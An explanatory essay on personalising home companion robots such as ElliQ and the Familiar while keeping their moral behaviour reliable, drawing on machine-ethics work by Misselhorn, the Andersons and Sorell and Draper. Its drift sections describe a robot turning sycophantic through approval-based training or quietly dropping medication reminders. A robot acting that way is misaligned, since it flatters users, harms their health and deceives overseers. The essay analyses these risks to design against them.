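# Adapting a home companion robot to one person while keeping its moral behaviour reliable

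## Home robots that get to know one person, and what reliable moral behaviour means

A companion robot is kept in a home to talk with, remind, assist or keep company with the people who live there. Researchers on ageing usually distinguish companion robots from service robots. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) describes social robots as putting companionship and psychosocial support first, while service robots carry out tasks and give physical help. Recent products blur that line, since the same device may chat with its owner and remind them to take their blood pressure tablets. These products also have memory, so a robot that stays with one person for years builds up a picture of that person's habits, wishes and values and acts on it. This can make the robot more useful to its owner but harder for anyone else to predict. The question is how far a robot can adapt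 to one person and still behave morally in a way that others can foresee and check.

### ElliQ and the Familiar

The Indian Express reports that the Israeli startup Intuition Robotics has shipped a few thousand of its ElliQ tabletop robots to older Americans since 2023, mostly through non-profits and state health departments. New York State alone has placed about 900, and some 300 people are waiting for one, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*. ElliQ looks rather like a reading lamp beside a tablet computer, with a head that turns and lights up, a touchscreen, and a physical button that wakes or silences it. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) explains that, unlike an ordinary voice assistant, ElliQ starts conversations itself and brings up personal details from earlier ones. Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old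 user in the Bronx, says that if she mentions a sore back, the robot asks about it later.

The evidence that ElliQ helps people is weaker than its publicity suggests. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) cites a pilot in which 95% of participants reported reduced loneliness, but the figure covers current participants, so it excludes anyone who had already returned the robot. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) was still recruiting adults aged 65 and over for a study of about eight weeks in their own homes. The pilot figure does not measure what the robot does when a person's health, privacy and stated wishes conflict.

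In May 2026 Colin Angle, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, unveiled a prototype home robot called the Familiar. WTOP News' *Roomba pioneer aims to crack the household market again* (2026) describes a plush four-legged machine that makes animal-like sounds, does not talk, and gradually adapts its behaviour as it learns from the people around it. Sales should begin in 2027. Its makers promise more change than ElliQ's do. Ira Renfrew, another co-founder, told Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, that Familiars develop distinct personalities and respond in ways that evolve alongside their owners. But Engadget's *One of iRobot's co-founders is now making weird little robot companions* quotes Angle at the launch as saying that he wants systems that "behave with consistency over time". These aims are compatible only if somebody has worked out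 which parts of the robot's behaviour should change with its owner and which should not.

### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

A robot "getting to know you" can refer to several processes. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by who starts the change, how the robot carries it out, and whether it keeps a lasting model of the person.

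| | Who starts the change | What it rests on | What lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customisation | The user | An explicit choice or instruction | A setting, until the user revisits it | Choosing the robot's voice or setting a health goal |
| Adaptation | The robot | Cues of the moment, or what suits people in general | Usually nothing about the individual | Speaking more softly in a noisy room |
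| Personalisation | The robot | Inferences about one particular person | A model of that person, which the robot keeps updating | Moving reminders to fit an older adult's daily routine |

Adapting a robot to a group is not personalisation, because people within the group differ. i24NEWS's *AI companion robot offers new approach to rising global loneliness* reports that ElliQ is quieter and more formal in Japan and more expressive in the United States. This adjustment does not help a reserved American. Andriella and colleagues point out that behaviour tuned to an average user can run smoothly and still fail to meet a particular person's needs.

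The same paper treats the three terms as regions on a continuum. A woman who tells her robot to keep quiet before nine has customised it. If the robot notices that she never answers before nine and falls silent, it has personalised itself. The robot's behaviour looks the same in both cases, but when she has set the rule herself, she knows it exists and can repeal it. She may not know about a rule the robot has inferred, and the robot may have misread why she did not answer (perhaps she was not yet wearing her hearing aid). Explicit instructions have drawbacks too, so this is not enough reason to rely on them alone. Customisation takes effort, and Andriella and colleagues note that it disadvantages users who lack the expertise, time or confidence to adjust settings, as many of the people these robots are meant for do.

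Personalisation also goes deepest in companion robots. Years of contact give the robot a detailed model of its user, and conversation on any subject makes that model broad. But Andriella and colleagues expect a model built from unrestricted conversation to be less stable and less dependable than one restricted to a single task, such as a course of exercises. They also catalogue risks such as manipulation and lost autonomy.

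### How the parts work together

Most current designs rely on a language model, a system trained on text to produce replies. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 user studies that put language models into physical or simulated robots. The systems in these studies have much in common. Microphones and cameras pick up sound and images. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and vision software either labels the images or passes them to a model that can process them directly. A memory system stores facts and episodes about the user and supplies some of them to the language model. The model then interprets the situation and produces words, and often a plan. A planner breaks the aim into steps, while simpler rule-based software often handles movement because it responds faster. Some designs add formal rules that state what the robot must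 or must not do.

ElliQ's maker describes a concrete version of the sequence. Before speaking, the robot estimates how likely the person is to respond, using what it can observe and the habits it has learned, and expresses this as an "availability score" from 0 to 100. It can talk if the score is high, but if the score is slightly lower it may only shift on the table or pulse its light. Next it ranks a few dozen goals for its owner's health, such as hydration, medication, movement and social contact, and picks one. It then selects personal memories to make the approach feel intimate and checks its wording against safety guardrails. The Familiar uses motion instead of speech. Crowe (2026) reports in *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots* that a compact model reads faces, gestures and tone, and a behaviour engine trained on thousands of short stories chooses a response based on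 personality, memory and situation.

Much of what makes such a robot personal is therefore stored in its record of one person, outside the language model. Two robots with identical software can act differently after a year in different homes, and an engineer who examined only the language model would not find out why.

### Moral action without a moral person

A home robot makes a morally significant choice when it decides whether to repeat a medication reminder or whether to tell a relative about a fall. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, argues that home care systems cannot avoid such choices, because they are meant to let a person keep living at home without a human carer always present. Her account of what this requires is deliberately modest. Some machines only have moral effects that nobody designed, and others have a value such as safety built into their construction. An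 explicit moral agent, in her terms, represents the options open to it in a situation and chooses among them by moral criteria. A chess program is an agent in the same sense, because it represents the position, works out the permissible moves and selects a promising one, although its programmers never prescribed that move.

Such a machine is a moral agent only in the functional sense that it processes morally relevant information. It has no consciousness, free will or capacity to reflect on its own reasons, and it cannot bear responsibility. Misselhorn compares it with people at what the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg called the conventional level of moral reasoning, who follow the norms they were given without challenging them. The word "moral" applies to the machine only because humans have moral practices, much as a chatbot's sentence about apples means something only because people use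 those words to talk about apples.

ElliQ is a borderline case by this standard. Its maker describes a ranking of health goals and a check on language, and neither is explicitly a procedure for weighing moral considerations. But putting hydration ahead of an undisturbed afternoon is still a decision about someone's welfare and freedom.

Misselhorn calls the chess program an agent partly because its designers cannot foresee every move, but the same unpredictability is a hazard in someone's home. For this reason, she doubts that care robots should acquire their morals purely by learning from examples. Such learning is opaque, it is hard to tell when a system has learned enough, and its later behaviour is hard to predict or explain. She asks for a transparent moral basis as well as good conduct. Transparency matters even more if the robot cannot be held responsible for what it does, because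 the people who are responsible need a way to check it.

### Reliability is not uniformity

Moral reliability has two parts. First, whatever the robot has learned, it keeps to its fixed limits, which are rules on its conduct that no user's preferences, history or approval can change. Second, its other moral choices change only for reasons that someone could state and defend. A robot that never crossed a fixed limit could still fail the second part by growing steadily less fair in the choices those limits leave open. The definition also assumes that the limits are decent, since a robot that always followed cruel rules would be predictable but not morally reliable.

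A robot can treat people differently and still behave morally in a reliable way. Suppose two people have each missed a tablet. One takes a painkiller only when she needs it and has told the robot so, while the other has begun to forget her heart medicine. A robot that reminds only the second person is applying the same principle to different facts. But if it reminded her less often because reminders cut conversations short and its software favours long ones, the difference in treatment would have nothing to do with her need for the medicine. A rough test is to imagine the two people's circumstances swapped and check whether the reminders would swap too.

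Treating all users identically can be the worse choice. For example, a rule that every robot must report every fall to the next of kin would apply even to a man whose next of kin has been emptying his bank account. People can often disagree about which differences are relevant, and the definition does not settle this. But it does require that the difference be something a relative, a care worker or an inspector could look up, such as a recorded wish or a doctor's instruction. A justification that the language model writes on request is not enough, because language models can produce plausible reasons for almost anything.

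### Mrs Adler's year

An invented case illustrates the demands. Mrs Adler is 82 and lives alone. Her daughter worries about her, and a care worker visits once a week. Mrs Adler's robot talks, remembers what she tells it and reminds her about her medicines. Over twelve months, she makes four requests of it.

- (a) In the first weeks she asks it to talk less in the morning.
- (b) Later she asks it to stop urging her to take a particular tablet.
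- (c) After a fall, she asks it to hide the fall from her daughter.
- (d) Towards the end of the year she says that the care worker steals from her, and wants the robot to agree.

The morning request affects almost no one but Mrs Adler, and a simple setting would satisfy it. With the tablet, her right to decide about her own body has to be weighed against a possible danger to her health, and the answer depends largely on what the tablet is for. Hiding the fall also affects the daughter, and not volunteering the news is different from denying it when she asks. In the last case, Mrs Adler wants the robot to agree with a claim that may be false, about a woman who is not in the room and could lose her job over it.

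However, a system that learns from its user's reactions may have trouble telling the four requests apart, because each time Mrs Adler is pleased if the robot goes along with her and annoyed if it does not.

### Drift and where it starts

Drift is a gradual change in the robot's moral behaviour that nobody decided on and that no relevant change in the situation justifies. Mrs Adler's quiet mornings are not drift, because she chose them. Extra reminders after a stroke would not be drift either, because her circumstances would have changed. But if by December the robot no longer mentions any of her medicines, and neither she, her doctor nor the manufacturer chose that, it has drifted. The cause could lie in any of four places.

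One is the value profile, the robot's estimate of how much weight a person gives to values such as autonomy, health and privacy when they conflict. From request (b) the robot may infer that Mrs Adler generally ranks her independence above her health, when in fact this one tablet upsets her stomach. Andriella and colleagues warn that sparse data make such inferences unreliable and that early errors can become hard to correct. A profile that was once accurate can also become outdated, so that the robot keeps acting on priorities the person no longer has.

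Memory and conversation can change the robot's behaviour even when the profile does not change. If the memory system stores "the care worker steals" instead of "Mrs Adler said that the care worker steals", the language model receives a suspicion as a fact whenever the subject comes up. Long exchanges can similarly skew its replies. Wang and colleagues list drift, hallucination and misalignment among the risks of generated interaction, though they describe the research they reviewed as largely exploratory.

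Training on approval is a deeper change because it alters the learning system itself. A developer who updates a model to favour whatever earned thanks or prolonged the conversation may reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when accuracy or fairness calls for something else. Request (d) directly encourages sycophancy.

Software updates from outside the home can also change how the robot behaves. In TechRadar's *'This is the robot I wanted to build forever'*, Angle said that the Familiar, then still in development, uses a mix of in-house and third-party AI models. He said he could not yet name them because the best model changes from month to month. If a manufacturer kept replacing models after the sale, each new one would interpret Mrs Adler's stored history afresh, and might take "stop urging me" more literally than the last. Each update is abrupt, but several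 over some years can add up to a change in behaviour that nobody chose.

The daughter cannot easily tell these causes apart, because she notices only that the robot no longer mentions the tablets. But correcting a profile will not help if the fault is in a stored sentence, and deleting the sentence will not undo an update.

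## Deciding what the robot may adapt and what must stay fixed

Designers have to decide which behaviours the robot may adapt, and which must stay fixed, before it starts learning from its user's reactions. A manufacturer that leaves this undecided is in effect allowing any change those reactions happen to reward. The decision is also needed for detecting drift, because nobody can tell whether a robot has drifted without knowing which changes its designers meant to allow.

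### Three classes of behaviour

The robot may freely adapt its manner and timing, such as how loudly it speaks, when it starts a conversation and what it calls its owner. It may also adapt how it weighs values, within bounds, provided that the result mainly affects the user. How hard it should press someone to exercise is a typical case, because health and independence can conflict and people differ about which matters more. Some limits must stay fixed. A plausible list would forbid the robot to injure anyone, to slip medicine into food, or to state as fact an accusation it has only heard.

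Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, want AI systems to pursue their users' preferences only within ethical boundaries, just as a person's tastes in food give way to a diet prescribed by a doctor. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, apply similar thinking to language models that adapt to individuals. They see benefits in such models, partly because the usual alternative is one standard for everybody, set by a few developers and typically fewer than 100 people who rate the answers. They also list risks, such as dependency and the reinforcement of a user's biases, and recommend controls graded by risk. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) had already proposed a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements. Both works on personalisation concern text systems, so a robot that gives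 reminders and witnesses falls needs its own list of what may adapt and what must stay fixed.

### Sorting Mrs Adler's requests

Four questions help decide whether the robot may adapt to a request. Who would be worse off if it did? Can the result be undone? Would the person endorse the change on reflection, once someone had explained what it would do? Could the request come from pressure or illness? The third question matters most when the robot infers what the person wants from implicit signals. Kirk and colleagues do not assume that a system adapted to someone, particularly through such signals, will produce results that the person would endorse as in their best interest.

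| Mrs Adler's request | Who bears the cost | Can it be undone? | Would she endorse it on reflection? | Pressure or illness? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Talk less in the morning | Mrs Adler, slightly | Yes, at once | Almost certainly | Unlikely | Manner and timing |
| (b) Stop urging one tablet | Mrs Adler | Depends on the tablet | Yes, if she knows what it is for | Possible | Weighing of values |
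| (c) Hide the fall from her daughter | Mrs Adler and her daughter | Not if an injury goes untreated | Unclear | Possible, for example fear of a care home | Part weighing, part fixed limit |
| (d) Agree that the care worker steals | The care worker | Hardly, once she has lost her job | Only if it is true | Possible, for example failing memory | Fixed limit on asserting it |

Even the morning request can affect her health, because a robot that stays silent until nine can't remind her to take a tablet due at eight. The robot should point out the conflict when she makes the request and let her choose.

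The tablet is a harder case. If it is a sleeping pill that Mrs Adler no longer wants, the robot can drop the subject. If it prevents strokes, the robot might stop urging her to take it but still mention once a day that it is due, and the robot should not record the dose as taken. The robot must get such facts from a doctor or pharmacist, since it cannot learn them from her mood.

A fixed limit on lying stops the robot from denying the fall to the daughter. Whether to keep quiet about it depends on weighing Mrs Adler's privacy against her safety, and the limit does not determine how long the robot should stay quiet or what it should do if she starts to limp.

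The robot must not declare the care worker a thief, but this fixed limit could encourage it to brush off Mrs Adler's worry. She may be right, in which case brushing her off would leave her alone with someone who steals from her. The robot can take the worry seriously without confirming it and help her reach a person who can look into it. How gently it does so is again a matter of manner, so a single request can involve all three classes.

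### The choice rule

The same structure can be written as a formula. In a situation *s*, the robot has a set of permitted actions, P(*s*). For each value *i*, such as autonomy or health, *vᵢ*(*a*, *s*) is a score for how well action *a* serves that value in that situation, and *wᵢ* is the weight that this person gives the value. From the actions in P(*s*), the robot chooses the one with the highest total:

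Σᵢ *wᵢ* · *vᵢ*(*a*, *s*)

The robot learns the weights from the person, by one of several methods. P(*s*) does not depend on them.

Misselhorn takes an example from Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics, in which a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. She understands the consequences, and the complications she risks are not too serious. Accepting her refusal scores +2 for respecting autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good. Continuing to persuade her scores −1, +1 and +1. If all three weights equal 1, persuasion wins by 1 to 0, but doubling the weight of autonomy makes acceptance win by 2 to 0. Acceptance wins whenever autonomy's weight is more than a third greater than each of the other two.

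We can add an invented option, crushing the antibiotic into her soup, with scores of −2, +2 and +2. With equal weights it totals 2 and beats both honest options. It would still win for a patient who gave autonomy 40% more weight than either of the other values. Taking covert medication out of P(*s*) rules it out at every weighting, however the robot obtained the weights.

This lets a daughter or an inspector find out what the robot will never do by reading one list, without access to a profile built up over years. The user's thanks or annoyance cannot make a forbidden action available again.

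Rossi and Mattei describe two earlier designs they helped develop, both of which give a weaker assurance. One represents the user's preferences and a set of ethical priorities in the same logical notation and measures the distance between them. If the distance is below a threshold, the system follows the preferences, even if they are mildly unethical; otherwise it looks for an acceptable compromise. The other design is a recommender, for instance of films for children. It learns from a parent's examples what to avoid and learns separately which films earn good ratings. The designer sets how much weight each gets, and at one extreme the parent's examples have no effect. Both designs can trade ethics against preference, which P(*s*) rules out for the actions it excludes.

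P(*s*) can still be wrong, because it depends on the situation, which the robot has to infer from its sensors and memory. If the robot has recorded as fact a false claim that the care worker steals, it may look up the actions permitted in a home with a thief. A false belief can therefore lead it to apply the wrong limits, even though the learned weights cannot change them. The scores may also be wrong, and Misselhorn questions whether goods such as privacy and intimacy can be quantified and offset against others at all.

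Actions that are harmless individually can also add up to harm, as when helpful reminders become coercion because the robot gives forty in an afternoon. The description of the situation therefore has to include what the robot has already done. P(*s*) must also never be empty, so the robot needs a safe default, such as stopping and calling a person, for when every ordinary option breaks a limit.

Finally, the formula does not limit the weights. If the weight on health fell to zero, the robot could respect every fixed limit while ignoring its owner's illness. To keep the weights "within bounds", designers have to set a minimum and a maximum for each one. They also need to prevent the user's approval from lowering the weights on other people's interests.

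### Why let moral weights adapt at all?

Fixing the weights for everyone would be simpler. Experts could choose them once, and every robot of the same model would make the same trade-offs.

The main argument against this comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. He used the term "burdens of judgement" for the reasons why careful and honest people still disagree about moral questions. Misselhorn lists six. The evidence is complex and often conflicting. People who agree on what is relevant may weigh it differently, and moral concepts are sometimes vague. A person's whole life experience affects how she weighs evidence and values. Some moral considerations are incompatible with one another, and often one value can be realised only at the expense of another. Rawls concluded that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about moral questions, not that these questions have no right answers.

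Misselhorn infers that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right matters especially in care when a decision mainly affects the person being cared for. The Andersons use ethics experts' intuitions to decide how to rank cases like the refused antibiotic. Misselhorn regards this as paternalism, and their later use of crowd-sourced opinion only adds the majority's view to the experts'. Age differences strengthen her point because people value different things at different stages of life. A designer of 40 is badly placed to guess how much privacy matters to someone of 82.

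Values also vary between places, and Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) argue in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* that imposing a majority's values on a group with a different ethos can itself be wrong. Like Misselhorn, they distrust morals acquired purely by learning. They propose instead a robot with an adjustable character, which they tested only in simulation. For example, if a resident acknowledges a medication reminder but does not take the medicine, the robot can remind the resident again, quietly log the event or report it to a care worker. Its settings for autonomy, wellbeing and appetite for risk influence which it does.

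Those settings can also let the robot break a built-in rule if stored opinions from an experienced care practitioner support the exception. One of the rules requires a report whenever a resident acknowledges a medication reminder and then skips the dose. That rule should never have been fixed, because the right response varies with the person and the drug. Designers should keep the list of fixed rules short enough to need no exceptions, because exceptions that depend on the robot's adjustable character undo the assurance that fixed rules are supposed to give.

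The argument from disagreement supports Mrs Adler's right to settle her own affairs as she sees fit, but few choices in a home affect only one person. Her daughter and the care worker are also reasonable people who disagree with her, and neither has agreed to live by her weights. Misselhorn, discussing a care system that attends to a single user, notes that family and friends can usually look after their own wellbeing. A visitor who finds the robot too loud can do so, but a daughter who has been told that there was no fall cannot protect an interest she does not know is at stake.

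A robot that adapts its weights might also end up merely serving preferences. Misselhorn tries to prevent this by fixing the list of values in advance and letting the robot learn only how the person ranks them. The robot then gives no weight to a user's enjoyment of insulting visitors or hurting animals, since cruelty is not on the list. But if the weight on autonomy grows large enough, the robot will still grant every request simply because the user made it, so that weight needs a ceiling. Within such bounds the case for adapting is strong, at least for choices whose burdens fall mainly on the user. For other choices, the same respect for disagreement is a reason not to let one person's weights decide.

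### Autonomy first: Sorell and Draper's framework

Bounds need a starting point, and Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, propose one. They wrote it for ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted a mobile robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion for frail and isolated older people. Their framework has six values:

- autonomy, or setting one's own goals and choosing the means;
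- independence, or carrying out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources;
- enablement, or having access to the means of realising one's choices;
- safety, or being readily able to avoid pain and harm;
- privacy, or pursuing one's goals unobserved;
- social connectedness, or regular contact with friends and loved ones and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

When these conflict, autonomy should normally take priority. A middle-aged man may choose friends his family dislikes, even if he relies on his daughter for meals and laundry. Growing old does not in itself take that freedom away, so anyone who would restrict an older adult should give a reason that concerns her ability to decide.

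Safety takes precedence only when the likely harm is major. If a woman would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the choice is hers, and she should be able to switch off the robot's prompts. Sorell and Draper concede that the line between minor and major harm depends on age, since a fall that is tolerable at 45 can be serious at 90. They still want a high threshold, because a low one would leave the person little autonomy.

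They do accept some firm refusals. They would program a lifting robot to refuse a user's order to drop her from a high balcony, even if her request were competent and fully her own, because the robot could not normally tell that it was. The same reasoning suits fixed limits in general. Designers can justify a limit without proving that the act is wrong in every conceivable case, as long as a mistake would be grave and irreversible and the robot cannot recognise the exceptions.

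To protect the user's privacy, the robot should not normally pass information to outsiders, though there may be occasions when it should report a fall against her wishes. If the bath overflows, it may shut off the water but should then ask her what to do next.

Some writers on care reject the emphasis on autonomy, because dependence and vulnerability are part of any care relationship. Misselhorn replies that this can patronise people who want to run their own lives. A harder problem, which Sorell and Draper consider, is whether a person's freedom to take risks should shrink as others give up more of their own choices to look after her. They generally put the burden of proof on the carers, but they set the question aside because their robot is meant for people with moderate physical disability and nearly intact minds. Someone who keeps the robot for years may well stop fitting that description.

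### What the ACCOMPANY panels said

The project put such conflicts to 123 people in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Nine groups consisted of older people (55 participants), six of informal carers such as relatives (30) and six of professional carers (38). Each group discussed four invented cases. Marie resists the robot's prompts to walk, although walking would help her leg ulcers heal. Frank does not want to join the online fishing forum that his daughter recommends. Nina is rude, and her robot withholds help until she says please. Louis gambles online and does not want anyone alerted when he falls.

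In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues report that participants in the older people's groups gave the householder's wishes great weight, sometimes even when this inconvenienced others. But they preferred compromises to a strict ranking, such as letting Marie watch her programme first and walk later. They generally accepted persuasion and rejected compulsion, though the difference between the two could be small. One French participant suggested showing Frank the forum by pretending to press the wrong button, because "sometimes you have to use fair means and foul". A designer who wants a fixed limit against deceiving the user cannot assume that every potential user would agree with it.

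The older participants widely accepted that the robot should have some default safety features for falls. Louis could try to get up by himself, but many participants were uncomfortable with letting him program the robot never to call for help. Participants disagreed about when the robot should step in.

The carers' groups also respected the older person's choices. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give way. Professional carers conceded less, and one would have told Louis that fall alerts were the minimum condition for supporting him at home. The most common compromise across the groups was to let the robot adapt within limits. Louis could have some choice over how long it waited and whom it called, but he could not switch the alert off altogether.

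The researchers wrote the study's cases to bring out conflicts between values they had already proposed, so it is unsurprising that participants talked about those values. Participants also only imagined living with the robot, and behaviour they approve of in a discussion may annoy them after a few months. Because the study is qualitative, it shows a range of views but not how common each one is. Still, it suggests that favouring autonomy is a sound default for the weights and that the weight on safety needs a minimum.

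### Whose morality sets the limits?

One criticism of fixed limits is that they impose their author's morality on everyone else. The research literature gives this criticism some support. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 publications on social robots in healthcare, education and homes, whose authors all worked in North America or Western Europe. The studies' participants came largely from the same regions. A designer who took the limits from this literature would impose a Western view without noticing. Views differ even between neighbouring countries. In the ACCOMPANY groups, Draper and colleagues found the Dutch participants much more willing than the others to let a robot insist on good manners.

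One reply is to keep the fixed moral rules to a minimum. A ban on injuring people or fabricating accusations depends far less on any one morality than a rule about politeness or gambling does. Removing the fixed rules would not make the robot neutral, because it would impose Mrs Adler's judgement on the care worker. But a minimal set of rules leaves many hard cases undecided, including most of what a robot should do after a fall.

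Public justification is more demanding, because whoever writes the limits must give reasons that people with different moral outlooks could accept. "Our company believes in honesty" is not such a reason. The rule against repeating accusations as fact passes, because Mrs Adler could be falsely accused too and would want the same protection. A ban on helping anyone to gamble probably fails, because it rests on a view about how to live that many sensible people reject. The test's weakness is that the company usually imagines the people it has to convince. It should consult some of them directly, including care workers, who have to enter homes where the robot has already heard one side of the story.

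Local deliberation can settle some of the remaining questions. A household, its carers and the provider could agree before installation on how long the robot waits after a fall and whom it calls. This allows for differences that people writing national rules could not foresee, and it takes less work than writing a rulebook for every region. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting a rule-governed driverless car to one locality would take nearly 200 ordered rules. However, the loudest relative may dominate the discussion, and care workers who arrive later have no say. Local agreements should therefore adjust thresholds only above the common floor.

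These replies refute the complaint when the limits are few and rest on public reasons, but not when they are a long list of a manufacturer's preferences. Even these limits can change over time. Rossi and Mattei ask how an ethical boundary can evolve as a community's moral views shift. People can revise a limit that no single user can move, provided they do so openly, give their reasons and tell the households concerned before the robot's behaviour changes.

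## Learning how one person weighs moral values

Fixed limits rule out some actions. To choose among the rest, the robot needs to know how much weight to give autonomy, health or privacy. Its makers can set these weights for everyone in advance with the help of experts, or the robot can learn them from the person it lives with. The Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, relied on experts and produced a working robot. The proposals for learning from one person are mostly paper designs or simulations, so the case for them rests more on argument than on trials in homes.

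### A robot whose morals do not adapt

The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, was named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A user entered whom an action would affect, how pleasant or unpleasant it would be for each person (from 2 to −2) and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the figures for each person, added the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The Andersons gave up this approach because a sum of pleasures can justify violating one person's rights for the benefit of others. Misselhorn adds that users may underestimate the harm to others when they themselves stand to gain.

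The Andersons turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, each binding unless a stronger one outweighs it. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, which a machine lacks. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that learns from examples how to resolve these conflicts. It handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are respecting autonomy, avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and doing good (beneficence).

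Each action receives a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. For non-maleficence, −2 means that the action will probably cause severe harm that someone could have prevented. Accepting the patient's refusal scores +2 for autonomy only if the refusal is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands the situation, is free of outside pressure, and is not influenced by pain, medication or irrational fear. If the health worker doubts any of this, accepting scores +1. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases.

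The program learned from four of these cases and from the same four with the actions swapped, which served as counterexamples. It used inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that covers every positive example and no negative one. The resulting rule also gave the experts' answer in the other 14 cases. *Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, states that a carer should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and the patient also faces either some harm or the loss of a great benefit. Misselhorn's summary is looser, allowing a challenge whenever the violation of autonomy is slight, but one of the training cases supports the stricter reading. In that case, a man's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, and the correct answer is to accept his decision.

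Getting all 14 cases right is less impressive than it sounds, because the cases all combine the same few scores and the standard of correctness came from a published discussion by two bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist. The result shows that a short, readable rule can reproduce one body of expert opinion. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, claim success only "at least in a limited domain".

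EthEl, their next system, applied the rule to medication reminders. A doctor or nurse enters when a dose is due, the worst harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to develop, and the greatest benefit of taking it. EthEl recalculates the scores as time passes. It reminds the person once doing so is morally preferable to leaving them in peace, and it notifies a relative or a medical service once that becomes preferable. A vitamin pill and a heart tablet therefore get different timetables, which they would not if the device simply called the doctor after every third refusal.

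The Andersons then put the procedure on a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, with the help of the roboticist Vincent Berenz. The robot can visit patients, bring them their medicine or remind them about it, and notify a doctor or nurse. According to the Great Bend Tribune, they later expanded its duties from three to seven, adding ones such as keeping commitments and staying ready for use.

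### The later principle and its thresholds

In a later version, the program no longer started from a given set of duties. An ethics expert described cases to it in a dialogue, and it worked out the duties as well as a principle for balancing them. The principle compares two actions by the difference between their scores on each duty. An action is preferable to its rival if it meets any one of three conditions:

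- it is better by at least 1 at avoiding harm;
- it is better by at least 3 at producing benefit;
- it is at most 1 worse on harm, at most 3 worse on benefit and at most 1 worse on autonomy.

In practice, the robot notifies someone if missing a dose would cause the patient any harm or lose her a large benefit. If she would lose only a small benefit, the robot accepts her decision. The principle as Misselhorn states it also needs an order of priority among its conditions. Without one, an action that is 1 point worse on harm can meet the third condition while the alternative meets the first, making each preferable to the other.

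The thresholds do not transfer safely between tasks. In Misselhorn's milder version of the antibiotic case, persuading the patient scores 2 points higher on avoiding harm than accepting her refusal, so the later principle favours persuasion. Under the earlier rule, the robot would have accepted the same refusal because the patient understands what she is doing. The two principles apply to different decisions (whether to notify someone, and whether to go on arguing), so they do not strictly contradict each other. But a manufacturer who reused the reminder thresholds for conversations about treatment would build a robot that pesters well-informed patients.

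Neither principle accounts for differences between patients. Two people who refuse the same drug for the same reason get the same response, even if one likes being nudged and the other hates it. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, also finds three duties too coarse, since they do not separate physical health from mental wellbeing or list dignity and privacy separately. Susan Anderson defends the reliance on ethicists, telling the Great Bend Tribune that if we look at how ordinary humans behave, "it's a pretty bad record". That is a good reason not to train a robot on whatever people happen to do, but a weaker reason to ignore what a patient says matters to her about her own body.

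### Misselhorn's moral avatar

Misselhorn's alternative is a "moral avatar", a care system that represents or extends its user's moral character. She intends it for people who are physically frail but can still make the fundamental decisions about their lives. In 2019 she noted that nobody had yet implemented this approach, and she set out the steps it would take.

The designers begin with a framework of values. Misselhorn takes hers from the capability approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen developed. It identifies what people need to be able to do and be in order to flourish. In this approach, people have a moral claim to these capabilities, which include life, bodily health and integrity, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life.

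Researchers then interview older people, individually or in focus groups, to find out what these broad values mean in care. Recording the answers is not enough, because people sometimes adjust their wishes to bad circumstances, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. An old man who feels useless, for example, may say that he does not deserve treatment. Misselhorn wants the researchers to discuss such answers with the participants, with ethicists taking part. The framework also keeps health on the list even if the man says that his own does not matter, which gives him some protection.

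The next step is to turn the values into choices. If the user has not moved for a while, deciding how soon and how insistently the robot should intervene means weighing autonomy against health. Privacy conflicts with health when the choice is whether the robot should constantly monitor her medical condition and report it to a hospital. Some people might decide that their robot should not be connected to the internet at all. Programmers have to translate these scenarios into something the robot can recognise, and the roadmap gives little guidance on how to do this. For example, a motion sensor may register the same stillness whether a woman is unconscious or absorbed in a book.

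When the robot arrives, its new owner goes through a range of scenarios and picks the option she prefers in each. In the simplest version, she does this by text on a screen. The system infers her value profile from these choices and applies it to new situations. If she ranks autonomy high and worries little about her health, the robot interrupts her less. She can also tell it whether its decisions were right, and it uses this feedback to keep refining the profile.

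The user must be able to override any of the robot's decisions at any time, because a robot that tries to adapt to her can still misjudge what she wants. But she can only override decisions she notices. If the robot wrongly concludes that she would rather not hear about a missed dose of medication, she won't know there is a decision to override. The robot should therefore occasionally list what it has decided not to mention.

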